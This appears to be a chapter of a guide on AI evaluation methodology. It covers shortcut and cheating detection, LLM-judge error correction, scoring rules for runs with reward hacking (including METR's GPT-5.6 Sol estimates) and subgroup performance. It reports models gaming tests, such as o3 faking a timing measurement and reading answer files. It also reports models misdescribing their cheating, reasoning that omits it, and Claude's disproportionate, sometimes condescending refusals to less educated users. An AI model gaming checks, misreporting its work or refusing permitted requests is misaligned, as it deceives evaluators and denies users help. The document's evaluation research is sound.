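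Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it.

These definitions can give different counts for the same runs. If a model breaks the rules by searching the web for a published solution but finds nothing, AISI counts the attempt, while METR's and CAISI's definitions, read literally, cover only cheating that works. If a model probes a forbidden system and then solves the task as intended, AISI would still record cheating, although the solution is good evidence of the ability being tested.

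Guessing the answer to a mathematics problem breaks no rule and exploits no bug, so it isn't cheating under METR's or AISI's definition. CAISI's definition could include it, because a test that marks only final answers gives credit for lucky guesses. To find out whether the model can do the mathematics, an evaluator needs to identify shortcuts as well as cheating.

### When trying candidates is a shortcut

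*Right Answer, Wrong Method*, published in August 2026, defines a shortcut by the role a technique plays in the solution. A right answer comes from a shortcut if, at an essential step, the model replaces the ability that the item tests with a method that experts wouldn't accept for that item. A judge has to decide three things:

- whether the item tests the step that the model replaced
- whether the method bypassed the ability or exercised it in another way
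- whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

Two chemistry solutions in the paper show why technique alone doesn't determine whether a solution is a shortcut. In both, a model had to identify a metal salt and did so by trying candidates. In one, the model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every condition and ruled out the alternatives. In the other, the model recalled thallium sulphate and checked only that it was 81% metal. It never calculated the metal content of the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its reasoning didn't exclude them. The paper classes only the second solution as a shortcut.

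The paper's main mathematical example is less convincing. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162.3, looked for primes between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplied sequences of them until one product matched. The paper calls this a shortcut because the search replaced the intended number-theoretic derivation, but the example doesn't describe that derivation.

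Such a search can prove the answer. The sixth root of the product, 200,162.3, lies between the smallest and largest of the six primes, so only five sequences of six consecutive primes are possible. A number has only one prime factorisation, so a sequence with the right product must be the answer. The paper elsewhere accepts candidate testing when experts allow the method and the check is conclusive, and both seem to be true here. The search would be a shortcut if the item's author wanted to test some other piece of number theory, or if the model only claimed to have checked the primes.

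Evaluators can avoid such disputes by listing the acceptable methods for each item before anyone labels solutions. They should also leave out items that test recall. An early version of the paper's judge flagged 75.5% of solutions to knowledge questions, where recalling the answer is the intended method.

### How adjusted accuracy changes a ranking

The researchers collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard specialist questions. For comparison, they added 603 solutions to easy problems, mostly from textbooks.

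Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 judged the solutions. They were given each problem and solution, but not the reference answer or whether the solution was right. Two votes out of three were enough to flag a shortcut. No model judged its own solutions, so both of the other models had to vote to flag one of those.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% to the competition problems and 37.4% to HLE problems. Difficulty doesn't explain all the variation. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest in the study, but its rate of 16% was the lowest of the harder benchmarks. The researchers suggest this is because its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

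They then calculated derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly by a method not judged to be a shortcut:

**derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of right answers flagged as shortcuts)**

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
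| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads Kimi-K3 by 1.2 points on accuracy and trails it by 3.7 points on adjusted accuracy. Neither lead is reliable, because the corpus has about 320 solutions per model, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 3 points. Gemini's low flag rate also needs caution, because Gemini was on the panel and flagging its solutions therefore took two votes out of two, which is harder to reach than two out of three.

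### How the judge's mistakes change the rates

To check the panel, the researchers had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions without knowing the models' verdicts. The comparison covers 293 of them:

| | Experts said shortcut | Experts said clean |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 63 | 32 |
| Judge passed it | 40 | 158 |
| Total | 103 | 190 |

The judge caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts, a sensitivity of 61.2%. It wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions, a false-positive rate of 16.8%.

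The researchers argue that every rate they report is a lower bound, because the judge misses more shortcuts than it falsely flags. But this balance depends on how common shortcuts are, and shortcuts made up 35% of this sample. If they had made up 15%, the same error rates would have produced about 17 misses and 42 false alarms.

The rate that a judge reports is a mixture of shortcuts it catches and clean solutions it wrongly flags:

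**observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate**

Rearranging this gives the correction:

**true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark answers. With the panel's error rates, it gives these results:

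| True shortcut rate | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 39% |

The judge overestimates shortcut use when the true rate is below about 30% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. This threshold is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and miss rates, 16.8 / (16.8 + 38.8). Seven of the eleven models had overall flag rates below 30%, so on these figures the judge overestimated their shortcut use.

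Applying the correction to the difficulty tiers lowers the competition rate from 28.3% to 26% and raises the HLE rate from 37.4% to 46%. The corrected HLE rate is uncertain by about 12 points either way because the error rates come from only 293 solutions, and that range does not include chance variation in the corpus.

The correction gives −33% for the easy problems, which is impossible. With a false-positive rate of 17%, the judge would have flagged about 100 of the 603 easy solutions, but it flagged about 13 (2.2%). Its error rates must therefore differ between item sets. The researchers take the 2.2% as a sign that the judge doesn't over-flag, but it shows this only for the easy problems, not for honest solutions to hard ones.

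The judge missed some shortcuts because it didn't redo the work. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. The judge caught 76% of shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry. The experts' labels may also contain mistakes, because only one expert labelled each solution.

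### Labelling a sample properly

The researchers have a better argument for their lower bound. They deliberately included many flagged solutions in the labelled sample, because a random sample would have contained too few shortcuts. An early version of the judge had flagged 107 of the 300. That choice distorts the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but not the share of flagged solutions that were really shortcuts, or the share of passed ones that were. The paper's appendix uses those shares instead:

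**true rate = share flagged × share of flagged that are shortcuts + share passed × share of passed that are shortcuts**

Experts confirmed shortcuts in 62.6% of the solutions the early judge flagged and found them in 20.7% of those it passed. If the judge flagged 200 of 1,000 solutions, about 125 of those and 166 of the other 800 would contain shortcuts, so the true rate would be 29% rather than 20%. For the three models whose solutions the experts read, this correction raises the estimated rates from about 31% to 37% in mathematics, 13% to 22% in physics and 21% to 38% in chemistry.

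The lower bound is therefore plausible for those three models on those problems, at least with the early judge, but it isn't established for the other eight. The same shares can't apply to the easy problems, because then about a fifth of the solutions the judge passed would have been shortcuts.

The experts didn't read any solutions by GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3, so the judge's errors could explain why the two models swap ranks. Suppose each model used shortcuts for 5% of its correct answers, and the judge flagged 61% of those answers. The flag rates would still be 21% and 11% if the judge also wrongly flagged about 19% of GPT-5.5's clean answers and 8% of Kimi-K3's. In that case, GPT-5.5 would keep its lead.

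Fiedler (2026) reports such a difference in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. One judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 means it never errs, it scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Fiedler found a case where using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

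To avoid this, an evaluator can label a random sample of each model's flagged and passed answers. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 items right and the judge flags 100 of those answers. Experts read 50 of the flagged answers and confirm 30 (60%), then read 100 of the 400 passed answers and find 8 shortcuts (8%). The estimated shortcut rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 8%, or 18.4%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 23%. Adjusted accuracy is 50% × (1 − 0.184), or about 41%. This takes 150 expert labels per model and doesn't rely on error rates measured on solutions from other sources.

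### Telling models not to use shortcuts

The researchers also tried to control which method the models used, much as the choice/no-choice experiments did. They gave the three panel models competition and HLE problems with several sets of instructions. The strictest set required the model to name its method, derive the answer and mark each key step as derived or guessed. If it guessed any key step, it had to say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. A milder set explained how solutions would earn credit and allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method.

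| Instructions | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Solutions flagged | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Milder | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

The researchers conclude that most of the lost score came from shortcuts. They argue that forbidding shortcuts should have raised adjusted accuracy if the models could have derived those answers properly. This happened on competition mathematics, where adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the models had to prove that their answer was the only possible one.

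The strictest instructions also lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Flagged right answers account for 4.8 of those points, and the other 3.4 are a net loss of right answers that the judge would have accepted. In physics, adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%, although few shortcut solutions had received credit there. The milder instructions cut flagged solutions by more than two-fifths without lowering adjusted accuracy, so they are the better choice for most evaluations.

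The standard instructions didn't mention abstaining, so some of the change may come from offering that option rather than from the ban. The researchers also based the instructions and the judge on the same expert labels, so the instructions may have taught the models to write solutions that the judge would accept. A fairer test would let models abstain in every condition and have experts read a sample of solutions from each.

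### Reviewing what agents did

A written solution only describes how a model reached its answer, whereas an agent's transcript records its actions. If an agent opens a page containing the answer, the transcript includes that tool call, whatever the agent later says. But transcripts are long. Many of the 6,390 that AISI analysed in an earlier study, from nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks, ran to over 10,000 words.

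The AISI researchers first read a small sample, then used automatic counts and searches to see how common each problem was. One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so those failures didn't show that it lacked the skill. Evaluators should therefore check how runs failed as well as how they succeeded.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a tool in which three language models read each transcript. The models receive a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, the run's score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases where the ratings average at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

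CAISI used the tool on logs from its past evaluations:

| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Produced the required effect without using the assigned flaw | 4.8% |

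These shares cover only runs where cheating earned credit, and the tool may have missed some. According to CAISI, failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. The averages also hide differences between models. All the SWE-bench Verified cases in the third row came from o4-mini, which did this on 5 of 498 tasks (1%).

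AISI counted attempts to cheat in its July 2026 analysis, so its rates aren't comparable with CAISI's. Every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, and the rate of attempts didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI used a language model to read the transcripts and calls the rates lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. It also worked to reduce false alarms, which matters because the rates are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cases than it falsely flags.

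AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Often a model described what it had done but said it was allowed, which AISI says may be a genuine misunderstanding.

Unclear rules make such misunderstandings more likely. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI admits that its earlier instructions had faults. The Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up walkthroughs. Those for CVE-Bench banned looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code. Clearer rules reduced the review tool's false alarms.

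METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and its three estimates of the model's ability depend heavily on how it treats the runs with detected cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so evaluators should publish their instructions beside any cheating rate.

### Comparing stated rules with answers

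An evaluator can also ask for the method along with the answer and check whether the two agree. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

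The team, which includes Melanie Mitchell, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the rule and the new grid. People then classified each rule as using the intended idea, fitting the examples in an unintended way, or being wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary.

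Given text and programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. If only answers with the intended rule count, o3's score falls to 55%.

The team couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's right answers, which makes the comparison with people less certain. In the extreme case where all of those rules were unintended, about a quarter of people's right answers would have used unintended rules, close to o3's share. People also saw images instead of text, so they had no colour numbers to exploit.

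When given the puzzles as images, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so accuracy understated how often it found the rule. It often failed to apply a rule it had found, partly because it misread the grids.

The labels were fairly reliable. Four people independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The models were less consistent. In three runs on 48 test cases, the overall mix of rules was stable, but only about 55% of cases got the same label every time. An evaluator can therefore estimate how often a model uses unintended rules, but can't tell from one run which kind it will use on a particular puzzle next time.

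The stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases checked, but this doesn't show that the model used the rule to produce the grid. A model could find the grid in another way and then write a rule that fits.

### Why visible reasoning may not show the method

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. This can fail to show the method a model used, because the model may not need to write it down. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested models without visible reasoning on over 30,000 questions. They estimate that under this condition GPT-5.5 can solve half of the problems that take a person about three minutes. A model could therefore guess an answer, test it and reject alternatives without writing down any of these steps.

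In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, models that cheated often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write at each step, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A leaked answer is a helpful hint, so this result suggests that reading the reasoning is an unreliable way to find shortcuts.

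Visible reasoning is still useful when it reveals a shortcut. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola and wrote "I've seen this". This is strong evidence that the model remembered the answer. A tidy derivation is weaker evidence that a model derived its answer, because it could have written the derivation after recalling the answer.

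Siegler could check children's accounts of how they added against their solution times. An evaluator can check a model's account of its method by testing a prediction that follows from it. If the account describes deriving the answer, the model should usually still succeed when the evaluator changes the numbers, switches off web access or adds a hint that points to a wrong answer.

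## Scoring runs that used a disallowed method

Once reviewers have found the runs that used a disallowed method, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring them. Each run can count as a failure, count as a success or be excluded from the score.

Suppose a system attempts 100 programming tasks once each. It solves 50 by allowed methods, passes 20 by reading a hidden file of expected answers, and fails 30.

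| Credit rule | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the 20 as failures | 50 / 100 | 50% | How often does the system succeed within the rules? |
| Count them as successes | 70 / 100 | 70% | How often does it pass by any means? |
| Discard them | 50 / 80 | 62.5% | How often does it succeed in the runs where it keeps to the rules? |

People often also want to know the system's clean ability, which is how often it would succeed if the answer file weren't there. The 50 clean successes count towards it and the 30 failures count against it. The other 20 runs don't show whether the system could have solved the tasks, because it had no need to once it had the answers. Its clean ability is therefore between 50%, if it would have failed all 20, and 70%, if it would have solved them all.

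An evaluator who discards the 20 runs and reports a single score is assuming that, without the disallowed method, those runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 80. At 62.5%, they would have added 12.5 successes to the existing 50, giving 62.5 out of 100, the same score as discarding them.

The assumption fails if the system uses the answer file mainly on harder tasks. Suppose 60 of the tasks are short and 40 are long:

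| | Clean successes | Disallowed successes | Failures | Score after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 45 | 0 | 15 | 75% |
| Long tasks | 5 | 20 | 15 | 25% |

Discarding the runs where the system read the file cuts the long tasks from 40% of the test to 25%, so the score goes up partly because the test has become easier. Weighting the scores on short and long tasks by their original shares gives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25%, or 55%. This corrects for length, but it still assumes that the 20 long tasks where the system read the file were no harder for it than the other 20.

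There is some evidence that models take shortcuts when they are stuck. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, weaker models used shortcuts more often than stronger ones on problems they didn't solve cleanly (64% for GPT-4.1, against 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). If shortcuts are a fallback, discarding the runs that used them will usually overstate clean ability. But a system may also take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly, because the shortcut is quicker.

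The range of 50% to 70% assumes that reviewers caught every disallowed success and that the system used only allowed methods in the 30 runs that failed. Any disallowed successes they missed are counted among the 50 "clean" ones, so the true lower limit could be below 50%. If the system tried an exploit that didn't work in 10 of the failed runs, it might have solved those tasks by allowed methods, which would raise the upper limit to 80%. Chance variation adds about 10 points at each end. Testing more tasks would reduce that variation but wouldn't eliminate the gap between 50% and 70%.

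### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The credit rule had a very large effect on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR expresses ability as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts a system will succeed in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI system works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to do most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

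**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR calculated Sol's horizon under all three credit rules:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
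| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. Other choices in the method matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human completion times had a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people.

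The estimates differ so much because few tasks show where a strong model starts to fail. If a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks and the test has nothing longer, its estimated horizon is 32 hours with a β of 2, 64 hours with a β of 1, and 256 hours with a β of 0.5. The evaluator has to estimate β from shorter tasks, and a small error in β changes the horizon a lot. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and in November 2025 it acknowledged that it had very few tasks longer than 20 hours.

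Discarding the cheating runs made this worse. If a model cheats in all six runs of a task, the task drops out of the data, and reweighting can't restore it. METR had no data left for several long tasks, which are the most informative about the horizon because a strong model completes nearly all the short ones. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of 40-hour weeks.

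METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Even the lowest figure depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and its interval extends well past 16 hours.

METR therefore relied on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It didn't believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

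The 11.3-hour estimate fits that conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But a good measurement would have supported the conclusion more strongly. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, cheating may have affected those too, and the model could depart from the trend.

METR's evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows that the credit rule doesn't always affect the conclusion. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, but METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk was the same either way. An evaluator should therefore start by calculating the score twice, counting the disallowed runs first as failures and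 then as successes. If the claim holds in both cases, the evaluator doesn't need to decide between the rules.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's newer task set includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. These longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, which should make long horizons easier to measure, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score a run in which the model used a disallowed method.

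### Closing the loophole and running the items again

If the claim doesn't hold in both cases, the best remedy is to make the disallowed method impossible and run the same items again:

1. Use the transcripts to find out how each disallowed method worked.
2. Fix the test, for example by removing the answer file or correcting the scoring program.
3. Run the affected items again with the same settings and budget. Include a random sample of the other items as a check.
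4. Review the new transcripts and compare the results.

Suppose the system in the example solves 8 of the 20 affected tasks once the answer file is gone. Adding these to the 50 clean successes gives a clean ability of 58%, with no need to assume how those 20 tasks would have gone. Chance variation in the 20 reruns creates an uncertainty of about 4 points either way, in addition to the usual uncertainty from a test of 100 tasks.

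The sample of other items shows whether the fix changed the test. If the system now fails many tasks that it previously solved with allowed methods, the fix may have removed something those methods required, such as an error message.

Reruns take time and money. A full METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, although rerunning only the affected tasks costs less. Someone has to find and fix each fault, and evaluators may also need to rerun the other models in the comparison on the repaired test. Outside evaluators may also have little time with an unreleased model, as when METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's summary of the Sol evaluation doesn't mention a rerun with the loopholes closed.

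The system may also find another loophole. If it solves 6 of the 20 tasks cleanly, passes 5 with a new exploit and fails 9, its clean ability is between 56% and 61%, which is still a much narrower range than the original. Each round of repairs should narrow the range further, until it is too small to affect the claim.

Telling a system not to use a loophole takes less work than closing it, but is less reliable. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test of four added instructions on one task, with 20 attempts per instruction. Telling OpenAI's o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most attempts. Instructions may work better on other models. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, told IT Brew that guardrails such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem.

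Strict instructions can also suppress honest attempts, and they affect some models more than others. With the strictest anti-shortcut prompt in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Claude Opus 4.7's derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0% because it declined to answer far more often. Gemini's hardly changed (43.2% to 42.6%), so the gap between the models grew from 2 points to almost 10. Claude's score under that prompt badly understates its ability.

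### For and against counting these runs as failures

The main argument for counting these runs as failures is that a task includes its restrictions. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program found the answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and stopped the system from measuring the real running time. The program would have been useless to anyone who wanted a fast way to do the calculation.

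The failure rule also makes the comparison with people fairer. METR generally gives people the same instructions as the AI systems and pays them more for better scores. By June 2025, METR knew of only one case in which a person had cheated the way the models did. If AI systems got credit for cheating, a time horizon would compare how long people take to do a task with how well AI systems avoid doing it.

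The main argument against scoring these runs as failures is that it combines inability to solve a task with unwillingness to follow the rules. Suppose two systems each solve 50 of 100 tasks by allowed methods. The first also uses allowed methods on the other 50 but fails. The second reads the answer file for the other 50, although it could have solved them all without it. Both score 50%, but the second could have scored 100%. More training in programming might help the first system, while developers of the second need to block access to the answer file or train it better to follow instructions.

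The rule can also penalise a misunderstanding. One METR task allows only a small set of programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether they were ignoring the restriction to get a better score or had forgotten it, so it left the task out of its cheating figures. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it changed a run to a failure only if the cheating was unambiguous.

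The failure rule therefore suits claims about how well a system will do a job within given constraints, but not claims that a system lacks an ability, because a system can score low under this rule while being able to do every task. The success rule is suitable only when any route to the result is acceptable in real use. Tampering with the scoring system rarely meets that condition, since most real jobs have no scoring system to tamper with.

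### Reporting two numbers

Evaluators should report clean ability and the rate of disallowed methods separately. For the system in the example, the report could look like this:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| **Clean ability** | 58% with the loophole closed; 50% to 70% from the original runs |
| **Rate of disallowed methods** | 20% of the original runs (20 of 100) |
| Original runs | 50 clean successes, 20 disallowed successes, 30 failures |
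| Failed attempts to use a disallowed method | None found |
| Disallowed method | Reading the file of expected answers, which the instructions prohibited |
| Detection | A model flagged runs, and two people reviewed each flagged run |
| Reruns | The 20 affected tasks, once each, without the answer file |

With these counts, readers can apply whichever credit rule suits their question. If c is the share of runs that succeeded cleanly and d is the share that succeeded by a disallowed method, the success rate is c when disallowed successes count as failures, c + d when they count as successes, and c/(1 − d) when they are discarded. METR's summary of the Sol evaluation gives the horizon under each rule but not the cheating rate.

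The report should also make clear whether the rate is a share of all runs or only of passes. In the example, runs that used a disallowed method make up 20% of all runs but 29% of passes.

The rate of disallowed methods should come from the same runs as the ability score, because it can vary widely between tasks. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. This may be because the model could see the whole scoring program in the second set.

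CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often each model cheats. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. These rates help a buyer compare models on the same tasks, but they don't show how many passes in another evaluation came from cheating.

Reporting both numbers matters most when the credit rule decides which system wins. Suppose a second system solves 55 of the 100 tasks and never uses a disallowed method. It scores 55% under every rule, while the first system scores 50% under the failure rule, 70% under the success rule and 62.5% if the evaluator discards runs that used a disallowed method. The second system therefore wins only under the failure rule. With the answer file removed, the first system scores 58%, but a 3-point lead on 100 tasks is too small to show which system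 is better. The difference in how often they use disallowed methods, 20% against 0%, is much clearer.

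## Measuring performance across subpopulations

Barocas and colleagues examine in detail the choice of which groups of people to compare. Once an evaluator has chosen the groups, calculating a score for each is easy. Interpreting the scores is harder, because some groups have few test items and different groups may give the system different problems.

### Faces and voices

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial products that label faces as male or female. One was the classifier described at the start, which failed far more often on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The face datasets used at the time could easily hide such a gap. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one dataset, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. A classifier that failed on everyone with darker skin in Adience could still have scored about 86%.

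In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five speech-recognition systems on 19.8 hours of interviews with Black and white Americans, matched by age and gender. They measured the word error rate, the number of words a system substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number the person said. The rate averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

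The average error rate understates how often the speech recognition systems produced useless transcripts. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of samples from Black speakers and under 2% of samples from white speakers. Such transcripts were therefore more than ten times as common for Black speakers, although the average error rate was less than twice as high. Errors were most common for Black men, and the gap was larger for people who made heavier use of African American Vernacular English. Splitting scores by dialect can therefore reveal differences among speakers of the same race.

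A large number of samples can make such a study look more precise than it is. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the matched recordings consist of 4,282 snippets from only 105 people, or about 41 each. If the errors on two snippets from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 4,282 snippets would give only about as much precision as 480 independent ones. Evaluators should report the number of people in each group as well as the number of items.

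### Language models and the person asking

A language model's answers can change with what the prompt reveals about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. The researchers also asked every question without a biography for comparison.

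One study tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. On science questions, Claude's drop for less educated users was clear, but GPT-4's was too small to distinguish from chance. The largest drops were for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Country of origin mattered less for highly educated users. GPT-4 and Llama did about equally well for American, Iranian and Chinese users. Claude did worse for Iranian users, but did better for Chinese users and American men than it did when given no user biography.

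Claude also refused to answer some users much more often:

| Model | Refusals without a biography | Refusals to less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.6% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Each refusal also lowered the accuracy score, even when the model answered the same question correctly for another user. Evaluators should report refusals and wrong answers separately.

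Every user asked the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drops. But language models wrote some of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves this way, although an assistant that stores details from earlier conversations may have similar information. Developers have since released newer models, so evaluators would need to repeat the test on those. They could also use the design to compare languages, if people check the translations, and to test whether safeguards vary by language.

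### How far small groups vary by chance

At 80% accuracy, a score from 40 items has a 95% margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. With 4,000 items, a hundred times as many, the margin is about ±1.2 points, only ten times smaller.

These errors matter more when an evaluator compares many groups and picks out the best and the worst. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% for every group. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will still average:

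| Number of groups | 40 items per group | 4,000 items per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 24 points | 2.4 points |

If a system's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups, and each group is tested on 40 items, its lowest group score will average about 68%. If the evaluator required every group to score at least 70%, this system would fail more often than not.

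Groups get small quickly when evaluators combine characteristics. Herlihy and colleagues describe a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Splitting the patients by race, age and gender gives 32 groups, and nearly half have fewer than 25 patients.

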